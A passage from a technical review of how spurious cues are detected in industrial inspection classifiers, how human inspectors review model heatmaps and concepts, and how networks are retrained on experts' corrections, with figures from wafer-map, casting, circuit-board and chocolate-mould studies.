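| Layout, count and radial position | 0.744 (0.734–0.753) | 0.943 | 0.917 | 0.938 | 0.348 |
| Full map | 0.856 (0.848–0.864) | 0.972 | 0.955 | 0.889 | 0.699 |

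Guessing would score about 0.125, so layout alone is surprisingly informative. Most of that information concerns two types of defect, edge ring and centre. Without them, the average for layout alone falls to 0.24. The other steps make physical sense, since a count is enough to recognise a wafer on which nearly every chip has failed, but scattering the failed chips in a scratch destroys the line they form. Near-full wafers scored slightly worse on the full map, but there were only 149 of them.

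These results describe the data more than any one model. Each network could use only what its version of the data contained, so a score of 0.383 shows that layout can predict the defect type, but not whether a network trained on full maps uses it. An engineer could test this by giving such a network maps with the same failures in a different layout.

A network that uses the layout may be justified in doing so. Wafers with the same layout may come from the same product and pass through the same process steps, some of which may tend to cause edge rings. Layout would then indicate a real cause. But the link between layout and edge rings could also come from the way the factory collected or labelled the maps. Tolani considers both explanations possible.

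Tolani kept wafers from the same production lot together in one set, and did the same with identical maps, but deliberately allowed the same layouts in training and testing, so the split cannot show whether the connection between layout and defect type is real. A test on layouts absent from training would show how well the model works on new products, and data from later months or another factory would show whether the connection lasts. Process engineers could say whether it has a physical cause. Even a real connection can be dangerous to rely on, since a network that has learned to associate one product with edge rings may misclassify a new fault on it.

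### Heatmaps that do not reflect the decision

The main objection to all these explanations is that they can look convincing and still be wrong. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (Jia, Zhao and Li, 2026) tested this on the same collection of wafer maps. Two convolutional networks had a balanced accuracy of about 90%, but their Grad-CAM heatmaps hardly depended on the wafer. One network's heatmap had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner for all nine classes, which here included wafers without a defect pattern. The rank correlation between heatmap brightness and the positions of failed chips was 0.04 for one network and 0.02 for the other.

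The maps were only 64 pixels wide, so Grad-CAM's coarse grid was especially limiting. The heatmaps might follow the defects better on larger images, but these results show that a high-scoring model can have a useless heatmap.

Jia and colleagues tested whether a heatmap reflects the model's decision by deleting pixels in order of their brightness on the heatmap and tracking the model's confidence in its original answer. If the brightest pixels matter most, confidence falls quickly and the area under the confidence curve is small. They tried replacing the deleted pixels with zero, which stands for empty background on a wafer map, and with pixels from a blurred copy of the image.

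| Network and heatmap | Area with zeros | Area with blur |
|---|---|---|
| Small vision transformer, attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 |
| Swin transformer, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 |
| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 |

Attention rollout, which traces how a transformer passes information between image patches, was clearly best when the test replaced image areas with zeros and nearly worst when it blurred them, so the ranking depends on how the test removes information. RISE, which blanks out random areas thousands of times and records the effect, scored between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks with zeros. This may be partly because RISE blanks areas in much the same way as the test does.

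On the MVTec AD photographs, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM for three of the four networks. The vision transformer's heatmaps overlapped most with the real defects but did worst in the deletion test, with an area of 0.770. A heatmap can therefore cover the defect without marking the pixels that the network's decision depends on. These results come from one training run per network. Jia and colleagues recommend reporting such a test, including what replaces the deleted pixels, alongside any heatmap used in deployment.

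### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations help when the reviewer doesn't know what to look for. They trained networks on hand and knee X-rays and pictures of dogs after adding one cue to a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background. They used the spurious score to confirm which networks relied on the cue, then tested four kinds of heatmap, TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence.

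Heatmaps highlighted the tag when it was present and the network relied on it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, their similarity to an ideal heatmap showing only the tag ranged from 0.47 to 0.88. But heatmaps from normal networks, which did not rely on the tag, scored from 0.41 to 0.81 on the same images. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it. None of the heatmap methods reliably identified the blurred background as a cue.

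TCAV gave fewer false alarms and detected the tag and stripes, but not the blur, when the researchers tested for them. When they tested only ordinary medical concepts, the scores did not reveal a hidden cue. In a 200-person study, participants who had not been warned about a cue did not conclusively reject the faulty models using any of the explanations.

A factory equivalent of the blurred background would be a slight change of focus between the sessions in which good and defective parts were photographed. A reviewer would have no outline to recognise and no obvious name for the cue to test. The frequency analysis that showed D2Neighbors' reliance on fine noise may work better for such cues than a heatmap.

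*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more hopefully than earlier work, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, address the related problem of a cue that is missing from the image under review. They added a red square to training pictures of sheep but not cows, and the network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Grad-CAM on one of these errors mostly highlighted the sheep, because the picture had no square to highlight.

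Bacha and George instead looked for the cause in the training images. For a test image and a training image, they calculated how each would change the network's weights in one training step, and measured how closely the two changes pointed in the same direction:

similarity = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train),

where L is the error on each image. The most influential training pictures showed sheep with the red square. A second calculation found which pixels in those pictures most affected the similarity, and they lay on the square.

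This could help a foundry trace a missed defect from mould A back to the letters on the defective castings in the training set. But the foundry's test set contained no missed defects from mould A, so reviewers would have had to start from correctly classified castings, which the sheep experiment did not test.

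## What can expert reviewers contribute, and where do they go wrong?

A heatmap or a concept can highlight a letter on a casting, but someone who knows the foundry has to decide whether the letter is related to the metal's quality. Factories ask domain experts to do four jobs: label parts, judge whether a cue is legitimate, explain where the cue came from, and overrule the system on the line. Each job needs different knowledge, so a person who is good at one may be poor at another. Researchers have measured labelling and overruling much more often than the other two.

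### What experts know that the images do not contain

An inspector has to apply a specification to label a casting. *Improving Manufacturing Applications of Machine Learning by Understanding Defect Classification* (Blondheim, 2021) gives the example of a surface that may have pores of up to 2 mm, and no more than four of them in 25 square millimetres. A casting with a 2.1 mm pore is scrap and one with a 1.9 mm pore is acceptable, although their photographs look almost the same. The limits can differ between regions of a part, as on the Bosch needles, and can change over time, for instance when a supplier improves the O-ring that seals a joint. An archive can therefore contain similar castings with opposite labels, each correct when the inspector assigned it.

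Some labels depend on things an ordinary camera can't record. Blondheim describes an experiment in which a foundry made 100 castings without changing the process, and X-rays showed that the pores differed greatly from one casting to the next. A hidden pore may become a defect only if later drilling or milling cuts into it, and the position of the cut also varies slightly. Neither a model nor an expert can predict the final label from a photograph of the unmachined casting, but an expert knows that the part needs an X-ray or another inspection after machining.

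An expert has to know what causes a defect to judge whether a cue is legitimate. Aluminium shrinks by about 6% as it solidifies, so pores tend to form in the thickest parts of a casting. A model that inspects several products might learn to reject the thicker ones. Unlike a mould letter, thickness does make pores more likely, but a thick casting can still be sound. A foundry engineer might accept thickness as a reason to X-ray more castings, but not to scrap one.

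To explain where a cue came from, a reviewer needs to know the factory's history. In the foundry case, the domain expert knew that the defective castings had come from a different mould. Other changes are easier to overlook. Blondheim notes that when a broken tool is replaced, the new one can cut in a slightly different place. The part is still within tolerance, so production continues, but the cut now exposes different pores. If the new tool also left a different surface finish, a model could learn to treat that finish as a sign of defects. A machinist could explain the connection, or a reviewer could trace it through the maintenance log.

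An inspector who overrules the model on the production line may have the part in front of them. They can tilt it under a lamp, wipe off dust or measure a pore, while the model has only the photographs.

### How reliable are inspectors?

Inspectors miss many defects, yet developers usually treat their labels as the truth. Blondheim cites studies of several manufacturing processes in which inspectors missed 20% to 50% of defects. *Assessment of the Effect of Cleanliness on the Visual Inspection*, a study of how people inspect aircraft engine blades, lists detection rates from earlier research: 67% for piston rings, 75% for precision parts for nuclear weapons, 68% for aircraft fuselages and 42% for cargo bays. The tasks are too different for these rates to be ranked. Blondheim adds that performance varies considerably between inspectors and changes over time as experienced staff leave and new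 ones learn the work.

A second inspector reduces the number of missed defects. If two inspectors each missed 30% of defects independently, only 9% would get past both. The real figure is higher because faint defects are hard for everyone to see, so inspectors often miss the same ones.

When inspectors miss defects, their labels can make a good model look bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 parts are defective, and inspectors label 70 of those as defective and 30 as good. A model catches 90% of each group and wrongly rejects 2% of the 900 parts that really are good. It will reject 45 parts labelled good, and 27 of these apparent false rejects will be real defects.

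Zheng, Fu and Chen (2025), in *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors*, report a possible case of this. They trained an anomaly detector on images of sensor coatings that inspectors had labelled good. It rejected 90 of 96 defective sensors but accepted only 210 of the 270 labelled good. (The paper gives the second rate as 89.3%, but 210 out of 270 is 77.8%.) The researchers attribute most of the 60 apparent false rejects to faint, real defects that the inspectors had overlooked. They support this with example images, not a count or a blind re-inspection.

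In a fair test, a new inspector would examine the 60 disputed sensors mixed with others that both the inspectors and the model had passed, without knowing which were which. Otherwise, an inspector who knows that the model flagged a part may keep looking until they find some mark. The same precaution would help in audits like the one at Los Alamos, where several models selected "good" training images for experts to review. Including undisputed parts could also reveal defects that both the inspectors and the model missed.

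### Overruling a score with and without a heatmap

The best factory evidence on reviewers overruling a model comes from a Siemens plant in Zug, Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked workers to approve or reject 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of them defective, within 35 minutes. Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and a quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of suspicious areas. The final sample was 48 workers with an average of 13.8 years' experience.

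In a second experiment, 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one lesion. They also received either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap.

| | Boards: score only | Boards: with heatmap | X-rays: score only | X-rays: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects or lesions detected | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
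| Correct scores followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong scores overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

At Siemens, the heatmap raised workers' detection of defective boards by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 18.4) without slowing them down. The model alone would have caught 92.9% of the defective boards. Workers who saw only its score did worse than the model, while those with the heatmap did about as well as the model.

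Most of the gain from the heatmap came from workers overruling fewer correct scores. Senoner and colleagues show in their supplement that the model was wrong on 5 of the 200 boards, missing two defects and flagging three good boards. On the other 195, the average worker wrongly overruled about 13 scores without the heatmap and about 3 with it. There is much less evidence on how workers handled wrong scores, because all of those decisions concerned the same five boards. The published percentages are consistent with 22 workers without the heatmap failing to overrule 15 of 110 wrong scores, and 26 workers with it failing to overrule 4 of 130.

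The heatmap may have helped mainly by showing people where to look, rather than by letting them apply expert knowledge. When the researchers repeated the task with non-experts recruited online, the heatmap raised detection by 11.3 points, about as much as it had for the factory workers.

The radiologists' results are less encouraging. The heatmap made them more likely to follow correct scores, but they also overruled fewer wrong ones. The paper reports no significance test for the difference in overruled scores. Both groups of radiologists still found more lesions than the model alone, 90.4% compared with 71.4%.

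Neither experiment tested a spurious cue. The Siemens model was an anomaly detector, so its heatmap showed where the board looked unusual. The results do not show how workers would react to a heatmap that highlighted a mould letter.

### When the highlight is in the wrong place

In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) gave participants from a university pool five seconds to decide whether a mould holding 81 chocolate bars contained a faulty one. A simulated AI announced its verdict before each picture. In half of the trials with this AI, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty". The researchers deliberately put some boxes in the wrong place, and the verdict or the box was wrong in 30% of cases. They tracked participants' eyes throughout.

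They ran two experiments with 30 people each. In the first, fractures were the hardest type of fault, with an error rate of 45% compared with 4% for air bubbles. The second used only fractures, and the table gives its error rates.

| Mould | AI output | Errors with verdict only | Errors with boxes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | "Faulty", box on the fault | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| Faulty | "Faulty", box in the wrong place | 29.3% | 54.1% |
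| Faulty | "Okay", no box | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| Good | "Okay", no box | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Good | "Faulty", box on a good bar | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows were statistically significant. Over all trials, the boxes cut the error rate from 24.3% to 12.5% and the average response time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds.

Eye movements help to explain why misplaced boxes did harm. With a misplaced box, participants searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds, compared with 2.6 seconds when they had only the AI's verdict, and the share of trials in which they looked at the real fault fell from 74.9% to 53.6%. Many apparently checked the box, saw an intact bar and concluded that the whole mould was good. The AI's verdict was correct in these trials, so anyone who trusted it blindly would have made no errors, and Müller and colleagues found little evidence of over-trust in the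 AI. Participants went wrong because they treated the box as the only possible evidence for the verdict.

A biased casting classifier could lead an inspector to look in the wrong place and miss a defect. Suppose the classifier correctly rejects a casting with a pinhole, but its heatmap highlights the mould letter. An inspector who checks only the letter would see nothing wrong and pass the defective casting, even though the heatmap accurately showed what the model relied on. Inspectors who find nothing in the highlighted area therefore need to search the rest of the part before overruling a rejection.

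If the error rates in the first two rows stayed the same, more than 55% of the boxes on correctly flagged faulty moulds would have to be misplaced before they did more harm than good. But an average like this can hide a serious problem if a spurious cue concentrates the misleading highlights on the defective castings from one mould while the heatmaps for the others remain helpful.

### Why reviewers may overlook an irrelevant feature

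Concept explanations require a different kind of judgement, because reviewers have to notice what a set of images has in common. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with 59 people and a simulated AI that classified pictures of trespassers near railway tracks as dangerous or not. Each decision came with five other pictures to show which features the AI had used. The AI had supposedly relied on any feature that all five shared with the original and ignored any that varied.

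The person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and their action were relevant to danger, but the background was not. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Rating when all five pictures matched | Rating when the feature varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the AI lower when it seemed to ignore a relevant feature, but not when it seemed to rely on the background. For 40 of the 59 participants, varying the background changed the average rating by less than 5 points. Another 14 gave higher ratings when the background stayed the same, and only 5 gave higher ratings when it varied. Yet an instruction video had warned all of them that the AI might fail on new pictures if the ones it had seen were too similar.

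When the distance varied, participants preferred a constant background, so they were more favourable to an AI that appeared to use an irrelevant feature instead of the most important one. Müller and Klausing suggest that people may have judged whether each feature was relevant to danger rather than whether the AI should have used it.

An earlier experiment with 33 people supports the same conclusion. In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller (2025) found that participants rated explanations that varied a less relevant feature, the person's action, lower than exact matches. They rated these explanations no better than ones in which every picture showed the same wrong action. People may therefore mistake a sign that a model can generalise for an error.

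In the foundry, a reviewer might see five patches with pinholes, all from mould B, and approve the concept because pinholes are real defects. Asking "Does the model use the defect?" would not reveal that the concept might also depend on the mould. A better review form would list each patch's mould, batch and date, and include a question about what else the patches have in common. Foundry engineers might do better than these participants, who were not experts in railways or AI, but neither study tested that.

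### Trust, fatigue and pressure to keep the line moving

These experiments probably understate some of the problems in a factory. The simulated AI in the chocolate study made frequent errors, which gave participants a reason to check it. Earlier research reviewed by Müller and colleagues found that people depend more on reliable cues, and so make more errors on the occasions when those cues are wrong. Improving an inspection system could therefore make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. Müller and colleagues also cite evidence that people verify automated decisions less when they are under time pressure, are multitasking or find the checks difficult.

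Fatigue adds to this. The chocolate experiment took about an hour, while factory inspectors do repetitive work for whole shifts. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, warn of "explanation fatigue" and suggest leaving out redundant explanations. They also warn that workers who depend on automation may gradually lose the ability to question it. They drew on two years of workshops and interviews with companies in industries including cars, aerospace and coatings, but did not measure either effect.

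Oppermann and colleagues also discuss tacit knowledge, which people use at work but find hard to put into words. An experienced inspector may sense that a casting looks wrong without being able to say why. If the software accepts only a fixed list of reasons, the inspector may pick an inaccurate one or let the casting through. With an option such as "suspicious, reason unclear", the inspector could send it for measurement or X-ray instead.

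Incentives may bias inspectors toward accepting parts. Rejecting a part causes immediate delay or extra work, while Blondheim notes that weeks or months can pass before a foundry learns of a defect found later in the supply chain. Inspectors pressed to meet output targets would have more reason to challenge the system's rejections than its approvals. Their recorded corrections would then contain many false rejects and few missed defects, and a model retrained on them could become too lenient. None of the experiments described here tested this. The Siemens workers received only their normal pay, and the researchers excluded six people who did not finish in time.

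### A review procedure

The evidence supports having reviewers judge the part before they see the model's output. None of these studies tested the following procedure as a whole.

| Step | What reviewers do | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge independently | Inspect the part and record a verdict before seeing the score or heatmap | AI as a second reader, in medicine |
| 2. Examine the explanation | Compare it with their own findings, search the rest of the part and look for irrelevant features that the images share | The effects of heatmaps and concept images, but not these instructions |
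| 3. Record reasons | Enter the final verdict on the part separately from their view of the model's reasoning | Nothing directly; this is a proposal |
| 4. Review planted cases | Inspect parts with known answers, mixed in with ordinary work | Known defects as a test of inspection methods, but not of reviewers' ability to spot spurious cues |

Judging independently keeps the model from influencing the reviewer's first verdict. As a remedy for over-reliance, Senoner and colleagues mention earlier research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think through a recommendation before accepting it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, reports that AI support for detecting brain bleeds worked best as a second reader alongside radiologists. It also found that explanations had both good and bad effects.

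Reviewing every part twice would be too slow for most lines, so a factory could apply the procedure to a random sample. The sample has to include parts that the system passed in order to reveal missed defects. Similarly, makers of sterile drugs inspect every container and often re-inspect a sample to confirm that the first inspection worked, according to *Science-Based Risk Assessment for the Categorization of Visual Inspection Defects*.

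Reviewers should record their assessments of the part and the model separately. If a classifier rejects a defective casting because of its mould letter, a form with only "accept" and "overrule" would record a success. Reviewers should also enter the size and position of the flaw, the version of the specification, and the mould and batch. Blondheim points out that a bare "scrap" or "acceptable" label discards the measurement behind the decision. With that measurement, a foundry could relabel old images after a limit changed.

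Planted cases test the reviewers themselves. *Comparing visual inspection methods for parenteral products in hospital pharmacy* describes a test with 16 vials, some free of defects and others containing glass particles, fibres or stopper fragments. Three operators checked each vial by hand and with a semi-automated method, and a machine inspected them 30 times. A foundry's test set should include defective castings from mould A, good ones from mould B, both obvious and faint flaws, and some heatmaps that point to the wrong place.

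As in the Bosch trial, a perfect score on a small set leaves the true miss rate uncertain. A reviewer who misses 10% of defects would still find all of 30 planted ones about 4% of the time. The planted parts must also look and arrive like any others. If they all came in the same tray, reviewers could learn to recognise it and take more care only when they saw it.

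## How is a model retrained on an expert's corrections?

After a foundry engineer decides that a mould letter is irrelevant, the model keeps using the letter until someone changes the model's weights. Most methods retrain the network both to give the right answers and to be insensitive to the evidence the expert has rejected. It is hard to specify where that evidence is, because the training program works with pixels, while the expert thinks in terms of letters, pen marks and pores.

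### A penalty on the wrong evidence

Much of this work builds on a loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, from Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*. For images n, pixel values i and classes k, it is

L = −Σₙₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙᵢ (Aₙᵢ · ∂/∂xₙᵢ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σⱼ θⱼ².

The first term trains the network to give right answers. The label yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the network assigns to each class. A confident wrong answer therefore adds a lot to the loss, while a confident right one adds almost nothing.

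The second term encourages the network to reach its answers for the right reasons. An expert supplies the mask A, which is 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 elsewhere. The derivative measures how much the network's log probabilities would change if a pixel changed slightly. In this term, only sensitivity to the marked pixels adds to the loss. The third term keeps the weights θ small, a common precaution against overfitting. λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

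Ross and colleagues chose not to reward sensitivity to the relevant pixels because nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be. For example, if a casting is clearly defective, a small change to one pixel of a pinhole should hardly affect the model's prediction.

The two-input model described earlier shows how the penalty works. Its score is w₁ times the pinhole input plus w₂ times the mould input, and ordinary training made w₂ twice as large as w₁. Let p be the model's probability that a casting is defective. If the expert marks the mould input as irrelevant, the penalty for each image comes to

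λ₁(1 − 2p)²w₂²,

which is close to λ₁w₂² when the model is confident. Shrinking w₂ lowers the penalty, and raising w₁ keeps the answers right. A defective casting from mould A has a score of w₁ − 2w₂, so the model starts to reject it once the mould weight is less than half the pinhole weight.

This correction needs no new photographs. The penalty can produce a model that would reject defective castings from mould A, even though the foundry had no images of such castings. But the foundry cannot use its existing images to check that the correction worked, because the old and new models would both score 100% on them.

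Validation accuracy is therefore a poor guide to choosing λ₁. Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the first two terms are about equal, and found that being wrong by a factor of ten made little difference. If λ₁ is far too high, the correct labels have little effect on training and the network does no better than guessing. One reason is that the penalty in the formula above is zero when p = 0.5, so a model that is completely unsure about every casting incurs no penalty.

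An expert's mistake is harder to notice. If the engineer marked the pinholes by accident, w₁ would shrink instead, and the model would depend on the mould alone while still scoring 100% on the test images. Ross and colleagues penalise the model's reliance on the marked pixels rather than deleting them, partly because human masks can be imprecise. This limits the damage from a slightly misplaced outline but does not protect against an expert marking the wrong feature.

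The loss was tested on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the network was trained with the loss and the square was masked in every training image, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on digits without squares.

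### The cost of marking every image

The researchers in that experiment already had the masks because they had placed the squares themselves. In a factory, someone has to draw them. At one minute per image, the foundry's 280 photographs would take under five hours, but an archive of 100,000 would take about 1,700 hours, most of a working year. If a letter always appears in the same place under a fixed camera, someone could outline it once and copy the mask to every image. Pen marks vary in position from part to part, so they would need individual outlines.

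An expert may not have to mark every image. Ross and colleagues made tiny artificial pictures that a network could classify using either the corner pixels or the top row. Without any marks, networks always learned the corner rule. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 pictures, 5% of the collection, made them switch to the other rule. When every training batch included some marked pictures, 50 were enough. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the networks used a mixture of the two rules, so too few marked pictures or too weak a penalty can leave a model partly relying on the cue the expert marked as irrelevant.

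These pictures were an unusually easy case because the cue was always in the same four pixels. Fifty masks might not be enough for a pen mark that varies in shape and position.

Ross and colleagues also proposed a version in which the expert marks nothing. The program trains one network, marks the pixels to which it was most sensitive, and trains a second network with a penalty for sensitivity to those pixels. It then repeats the process, and an expert chooses among the resulting networks, which are all accurate but for different reasons. On the digits with grey squares, one repetition was enough to restore normal accuracy, although the last networks in the series sometimes began to use the squares again.

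This would suit an expert who can recognise a good explanation but has no time to draw masks. It would work less well for the foundry's classifier, which used both pinholes and letters. An automatic mask of the pixels that most affect the classifier's output could cover both, and the second network would then have to avoid relying on the pinholes, which are real defects, as well as the letters.

### Rejecting a concept once for all images

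Posada-Moreno and Trimpe (2024), in *Closing the Loop with Concept Regularization*, reduce the marking to a single decision for each concept. Their method, CoRe, relies on ECLAD, the concept extractor that outlines each concept pixel by pixel. It has five steps:

1. ECLAD extracts the concepts that a trained network, called the teacher, responds to.
2. An expert looks at examples of each concept, picks out those with the wrong importance and gives each a target. For a spurious cue the natural target is 0.
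3. ECLAD's outlines of the rejected concepts become masks for all the training images.
4. A second network, the student, trains on the usual labels with an added penalty for sensitivity inside those masks.
5. ECLAD analyses the student, and the expert checks whether the importance of each concept has moved towards its target.

For an image x, the added penalty is

L_CoRe = Σⱼ ‖∇ₓg(f′(x)) ⊙ mⱼ‖ / ‖mⱼ‖.

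Here f′ is the student, mⱼ is the mask of rejected concept j, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The function g turns the network's outputs into one number, which for two classes is proportional to the gap between the two outputs. The gradient therefore measures how much a small change in each pixel would widen or narrow the gap between "good" and "defective".

Dividing by the size of the mask keeps a concept from counting more just because it covers more pixels. If the gradient is 0.1 at every pixel of a 400-pixel mask, the top of the fraction is 0.1 × √400 = 2 and the bottom is √400 = 20, so the result is 0.1. A 100-pixel mask with the same gradient also gives 0.1.

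Posada-Moreno and Trimpe tested CoRe on casting images to which they had added a red mark. ECLAD found three relevant concepts in the teacher: pinholes, the red mark, and a halo of pixels around the mark. The researchers treated the mark and the halo as biases and trained students in three ways.

| Network | Pinholes | Red mark | Halo | Average of mark and halo | Alignment gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
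| Teacher | 0.81 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.72 | – |
| All layers retrained from the teacher's weights | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Only the classification layers retrained ("fine-tuning") | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| New network trained from scratch | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The alignment gain comes from a score that averages the distance between each concept's measured importance Iⱼ and the expert's target Iⱼʰ:

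IAS = (1/n) Σⱼ |Iⱼ − Iⱼʰ|.

A lower score is better. If the target for both biases is 0, the teacher scores (0.44 + 1.00)/2 = 0.72 and the fine-tuned student scores (0.04 + 0.00)/2 = 0.02, a gain of 0.70. The abstract does not give the targets, but targets of 0 reproduce all three published gains.

The rise in the pinhole score is harder to interpret. The highest score in every row is 1.00, which suggests that the scores are relative to each network's most important concept. If so, the pinhole score would rise to 1.00 as soon as the halo score fell below it, even if the network had become no more sensitive to pinholes.

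The halo was more important to the teacher than the red patch itself, so an expert who rejected only the obvious patch would have missed the larger bias. Even after the researchers rejected both, the halo still had an importance of 0.51 in the network trained from scratch, possibly because the masks outline the pixels the teacher responded to and a new network can learn to use slightly different ones.

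If an inspector had drawn the mark around a real pinhole, the halo might include part of the defect, and penalising the halo would also make the network less sensitive to that part. The test does not show how often this would happen, although pinholes were the most important concept in all three student models.

The abstract calls its results preliminary and shows the best of several settings. It reports no accuracy on ordinary castings or on defective castings without a red mark, so it is unknown how many missed defects CoRe would prevent. The doctoral dissertation *Concept-based explanations for neural networks* (Posada Moreno, 2024) presents CoRe alongside SPACE and ECLAD as a way to reduce undesired biases, but its summary adds no figures.

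The importance scores could also overstate the improvement, because a gradient describes the effect of only a small change to a pixel. A network can be insensitive to slight changes in a red mark's colour and still give a different answer when the whole mark is added or removed. Covering the mark and checking whether the decision changes would test this directly.

### Describing the classes in words

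An expert who makes only one decision per concept still has to interpret concept images. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (CVPR 2026), Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues let the expert write a short description of each class instead. For knee X-rays, the description of a healthy joint includes normal spacing, smooth surfaces and no deformities. A large vision-language model then uses the descriptions to evaluate a smaller network's heatmaps.

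The method starts by choosing the training images on which the small network is most confident, on the assumption that shortcuts are easy to learn and produce confident answers. On the knee X-rays, where the cue was a hospital tag with the letter L or R, 56% of the images chosen this way had a tag, compared with 25% of randomly chosen ones.

For each chosen image, the program makes a heatmap and keeps only the areas that raised the score for the class being explained. It groups these into a few regions (seven in the medical tests) and colours each one. The vision-language model, called the critic, receives the original image, the coloured regions, an overlay of the two and the expert's description. It describes what each region covers and whether that is relevant to the class. A second model, the judge, turns this text into a yes or no for each region. The rejected regions become the mask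 A in the loss from Ross and colleagues, and the small network trains further on a mix of masked and ordinary images.

The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, such as arthritic knees with a hospital tag when most tagged training images showed healthy ones. The critic's own accuracy had a clear effect on the knee results:

| Critic and judge | Accuracy of verdicts on regions | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
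|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 20 points |

The preprint *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* (2025) defines the accuracy of verdicts in two ways. In the main text, it is the share of rejected regions that contained the cue. In the supplement, it is the share of cue-containing regions that were rejected. The difference would matter in a foundry, because a low score on the first measure means that the critic is masking real evidence, while a low score on the second means that it is leaving the cue in place.

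The supplement also reports that, with GPT-4o as critic, worst-group accuracy rose from 3% to 19% on the knee images and from 23% to 45% on photographs of skin lesions, where the cue was a coloured bandage. Both results are still below the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes. Overall accuracy rose by about one percentage point in both cases. Even with GPT-5, whose verdicts were perfect, the gain on the knee images was only 20 points, so better critics alone would not solve the problem there.

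Koebler and colleagues also asked 18 people with a data science background and some familiarity with medical imaging to assess the method. The participants agreed with the critic's choice of irrelevant regions in 88% of cases and with its reasoning in 87%. In 86% of cases, they thought the retrained network's heatmaps matched their expectations better than the original's. A network can evidently satisfy reviewers while still getting most of its worst-performing group wrong. The participants were also not the medical specialists whose knowledge the method is meant to capture.

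The critic's instructions listed bandages as a spurious cue in the skin images and the letters R and L as spurious cues in the knee images. In those tests the method mostly automated mask drawing, so a foundry would still have to discover first that the mould letter is a spurious cue. On the skin images, however, the critic rejected every region that did not cover the lesion, which could also remove cues that nobody had listed, such as shadows or reflections. Removing unlisted cues this way is possible only if the expert can describe the real evidence clearly. Koebler and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have learned some patterns by intuition and find them hard to put into words.

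A cue that touches the real evidence is a problem here too. For the knee images, the judge was told to reject a region containing both a tag and part of the joint, unless the part of the joint was large. Rejecting such a region discourages the model from using real evidence, while accepting it leaves the cue in place. When the researchers drew the regions with SAM, the general segmentation model used at Los Alamos, it often put the tag and the knee in one region, and worst-group accuracy rose by 11 points instead of 16. A letter cast beside a spot where pinholes often form would be at least as hard to separate from the defect.

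The third test used the digits with grey squares. As the researchers increased the penalty weight, accuracy rose to nearly the level achieved with exact masks, then dropped sharply at a weight of 100,000. They used a weight of 1 on the medical images, so a value that works for one task may not work for another. None of the three datasets showed factory parts.

### Guiding a network towards the defect

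The methods so far penalise the model for using the wrong evidence. Attention-guided training instead gives the network a target heatmap and adds any mismatch to the loss, an approach that Ross and colleagues avoided. "Attention" here means the areas that a heatmap or a layer's activity emphasises.

The most careful industrial test comes from the German Aerospace Center. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) trained networks to locate the tip of a fatigue crack in aluminium specimens from maps of how far each point on the surface had moved under load. In earlier work, one network's heatmaps had followed the path of the crack, where such measurements often contain errors. A standard formula from fracture mechanics gives the stress around a crack tip, so the researchers could calculate a better target for the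 heatmap in every image without anyone drawing it.

Their loss was

L = Dice(y, ŷ) + λ[1 − cos(Φ, Φ̂)].

The first part of the loss measures how poorly the marked crack tip overlaps with the true one. In the second part, Φ is the network's heatmap and Φ̂ is the target, and the cosine is 1 when the two have the same pattern. Because an untrained network's heatmaps are meaningless, the networks trained in the ordinary way for 30 passes through the data, then with the full loss for 370 more.

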